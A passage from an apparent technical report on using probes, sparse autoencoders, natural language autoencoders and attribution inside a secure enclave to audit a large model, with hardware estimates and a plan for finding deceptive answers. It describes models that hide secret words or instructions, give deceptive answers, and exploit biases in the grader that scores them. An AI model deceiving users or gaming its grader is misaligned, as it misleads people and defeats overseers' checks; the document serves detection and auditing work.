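NLAs often invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that the descriptions contain more information than the text does. In the test, Qwen3-8B had to identify facts about a document, such as the native language of an essay's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when given the NLA's descriptions than when given the document.

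Memory is the main obstacle on a single machine. The verbalizer is a full-size model, so it needs another 1,000 GB in the running example. On eight B200s, the team would have to save the chosen activations, unload the studied model and then load the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs generate about 500 tokens per activation, so describing 10,000 activations would take 33 minutes at 2,500 tokens per second. At the same rate, describing every token in 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take 46 days.

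The owner would have to train the NLA elsewhere. If the reconstructor keeps two-thirds of the layers, training all the weights of both copies would take about 27 TB, more than a Vera Rubin rack holds. Even for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s.

An NLA from an earlier version of the model may be good enough. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to lightly fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of four models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from reused NLAs included a fine-tuned model's secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. That is frequent enough for the team to notice the word if it reads descriptions from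 several tokens.

### Probes or SAEs

With good labels, a probe is usually a better detector than an SAE. A single SAE latent is in effect a linear detector that wasn't trained for the task, while a linear probe can learn the same direction or a better one. Given enough examples, the probe should therefore do at least as well as the best latent on data similar to its training set. Training a probe also takes only thousands of labeled activations, while training an SAE takes tens of millions of unlabeled ones.

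SAEs have had mixed results on practical detection tasks. In the secret-keeping tests that Karvonen and colleagues used, an SAE-based method was the best earlier white-box approach for detecting a model's assumption about the user's gender, but methods that translate activations directly into likely tokens were better for detecting secret words and hidden instructions. The oracle outperformed the best earlier approach in each case.

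Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor different tools and asked it to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the wider idea of exploiting the grader. An NLA did surface that idea, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned it. In an earlier study of the same model, SAEs succeeded when their training text included the documents that had taught the model about the biases, which is another reason to include text about the suspected behavior.

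**The case for an SAE is strongest when nobody knows what to label.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker early on, and this helped the team find faulty training data. Nobody would have built a probe for that in advance. An SAE allows the same kind of open-ended search and, unlike an NLA, can run on every token. Its calculation is also much simpler, which leaves less room for fabricated details. Someone still has to work out what each latent means by looking at the text that activates it.

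### What has been shown and what should fit

The sizes below are for the running example. The last two columns cover what researchers have demonstrated.

| Method | Extra GPU memory | Data moved | Data stored | Gradients through the model? | Largest model shown | Inside an enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, six layers, 10,000 answers | 0.2 MB | 240 KB of scores, or 86 GB with activations | Same | No | Kimi K3, 2.8T | Recording step only, on GLM-5.1 (744B) |
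| Steering vectors, 61 layers | 0.9 MB | 0.9 MB | 0.9 MB | No | GLM-5, about 745B | No |
| Activation oracle, already trained | Up to 20 GB, plus 1.8 GB per transcript | Up to 20 GB | Up to 20 GB | Only for training | Llama 3.3 70B; Claude Opus 4.6 (size undisclosed) | No |
| NLA, already trained | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | Only for training | Claude Opus 4.6 (size undisclosed) | No |
| SAE, 65,536 latents, one layer | 1,270 GB to train, 1.9 GB to use | 1.2 TB each way | 1.2 TB | No | GPT-4 (size undisclosed) | No |
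| Attribution patching | About 40 GB | 0.5 MB per prompt | 0.5 MB per prompt | Yes | Qwen3 32B, with a related method | No |
| Attribution graphs, per-layer transcoders | 115 GB, plus the graph | 115 GB | 115 GB, plus 0.6 MB per pruned graph | Yes | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B; Claude Opus 4.6 with SAE latents | No |

The GLM-5.1 test is the only published enclave result here, and it covered recording activations. A linear probe requires little more than that, because it adds one dot product per activation. Steering requires only slightly more than a probe, since a hook that can copy an activation can usually change it too.

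The SAE estimate depends on more assumptions. Goodfire has recorded enough activations from a trillion-parameter model to train an SAE, and other teams have trained language models in confidential mode, but nobody appears to have published a test of both together. Attribution is the most speculative entry because it requires software that can handle a trillion parameters, 8-bit weights and gradients together. A team can test that software on an open model first.

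### A complete plan for the running example

Suppose a reviewer wants to find deceptive answers to 10,000 secret prompts and learn what causes them. The machine has eight B200s and a confidential VM with 2 TB of free memory.

1. **Train the probes.** Run the public FIBS transcripts through the model and save the last token's activation at six layers, which takes 14 GB. If the transcripts average 1,000 tokens, this takes 3.2 hours. Set some transcripts aside for testing.
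2. Generate answers to the secret prompts with CUDA graphs on and no recording. At 500 tokens per answer and 2,500 tokens per second, this takes 33 minutes.
3. **Screen the answers.** Run each prompt and answer through the model again, 2,000 tokens in total, and compute the probe scores on the GPU. Save activations for the last 100 tokens at six layers so that new probes, such as one for test awareness, won't need another run. This takes 24 minutes and 86 GB.
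4. Read the flagged transcripts and a similar number of unflagged ones. At the rates from *AgentDecept*, with 1% of answers deceptive, the probes would flag about 255.
5. **Train an SAE** at the layer where the probes worked best, using the earlier recipe with 80 million reused activations. Include text similar to the flagged transcripts. This takes about five hours, with the model removed from GPU memory during training.
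6. Reload the model in software that supports gradients and find which latents are active on the flagged transcripts but not on the others.
7. **Run attribution on 100 selected transcripts.** Each needs a matched prompt that gets an honest answer. Then rerun the model for the 50 highest-scoring components in each transcript. At a fifth of the serving speed, this takes about an hour.

The same backward pass can score the SAE's latents. Removing latent $i$ changes the activation by $-f_i d_i$, so its estimated contribution to the output measure $m$ is

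$$f_i\, d_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

If a latent that seems to stand for "the user can't check this" scores highly across many lies, the reviewer can suppress it and see whether the model becomes more honest.

| Stage | GPU memory for the study | GPU to CPU | CPU to GPU | Encrypted disk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model | – | – | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 4 minutes |
| Train probes | Under 2 GB | 14 GB | – | 14 GB | 3.2 hours |
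| Generate and screen answers | Under 2 GB | 86 GB | – | 86 GB | 1 hour |
| Record activations and train the SAE | 1,270 GB | 1,160 GB | 1,160 GB | 1,190 GB | 5 hours |
| Reload the model | – | – | 1,000 GB | – | 4 minutes |
| Attribution | About 40 GB | Under 1 GB | Under 1 GB | Under 1 GB | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **1,270 GB at peak** | **1,260 GB** | **3,160 GB** | **2,290 GB** | **About 10.5 hours** |

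Everything fits on one 3.8 TB drive, and peak memory use is within the server's 1,464 GB of GPU memory. The probe scores and attribution maps total about 50 MB, so they could leave the enclave within a day under the earlier example limit of 100 MB, and the SAE can stay inside.

These times exclude code review, failed runs and manual reading of transcripts, so the team should book the machine for at least a week. If time runs short, the SAE is the first thing to drop, because the probes and attribution both work without it. Dropping it halves the machine time and removes most of the disk use beyond the model itself.

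### What external evaluators ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for external evaluations, based on existing practice and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The first covers queries, raw reasoning and versions of the model without safety training. The second adds fine-tuning, control over sampling and the probabilities of output tokens. The third adds full activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function. According to the paper, outside evaluators had not yet tried the third level on a closed model.

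RUSI adopted the same three levels after workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, but includes selected activations at the second level. Tlaie and Farrell go further and count SAEs, steering and attribution patching as grey-box access. Since the definitions differ, an evaluator should ask for specific operations, such as "record six layers" or "run a backward pass".

| Request | Could this machine serve it? |
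|---|---|
| Outputs, raw reasoning, token probabilities and sampling control | Yes, with limits on exporting full logits |
| Reading activations | Yes, with raw activations kept inside |
| Changing activations | Probably, with steering hooks |
| Gradients | The memory fits, but the software needs testing |
| Fine-tuning, including with a custom loss | Small adapters only |
| The owner's safety classifiers | Yes, if the owner supplies them and they fit |
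| Training data | Samples or controlled searches, if the owner agrees |
| Internal test reports and safety documents | This needs the owner's cooperation, not a GPU |

The hardware falls furthest short for fine-tuning. Training all of the running example's weights in the usual way would take about 16 TB of GPU memory, over ten times what the server has. Training an adapter can reveal some hidden capabilities, but an evaluator who needs full fine-tuning will have to use the owner's training cluster.

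RUSI's risk assessment also supports separating read access from write access. It rates read access to internals as high-risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and write access as high-risk for tampering, removal of safeguards and misuse. An enclave with strict export rules can reduce the risk of theft, but it does less to stop an approved evaluator from steering a model into giving dangerous answers. The owner may therefore still want to log steering experiments and restrict what text leaves the enclave.

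A model's owner may find it easier to give evaluators time than access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. The plan above needs less than a day of computing, so 20 business days would allow several repeats unless the owner took most of that time to approve the code.
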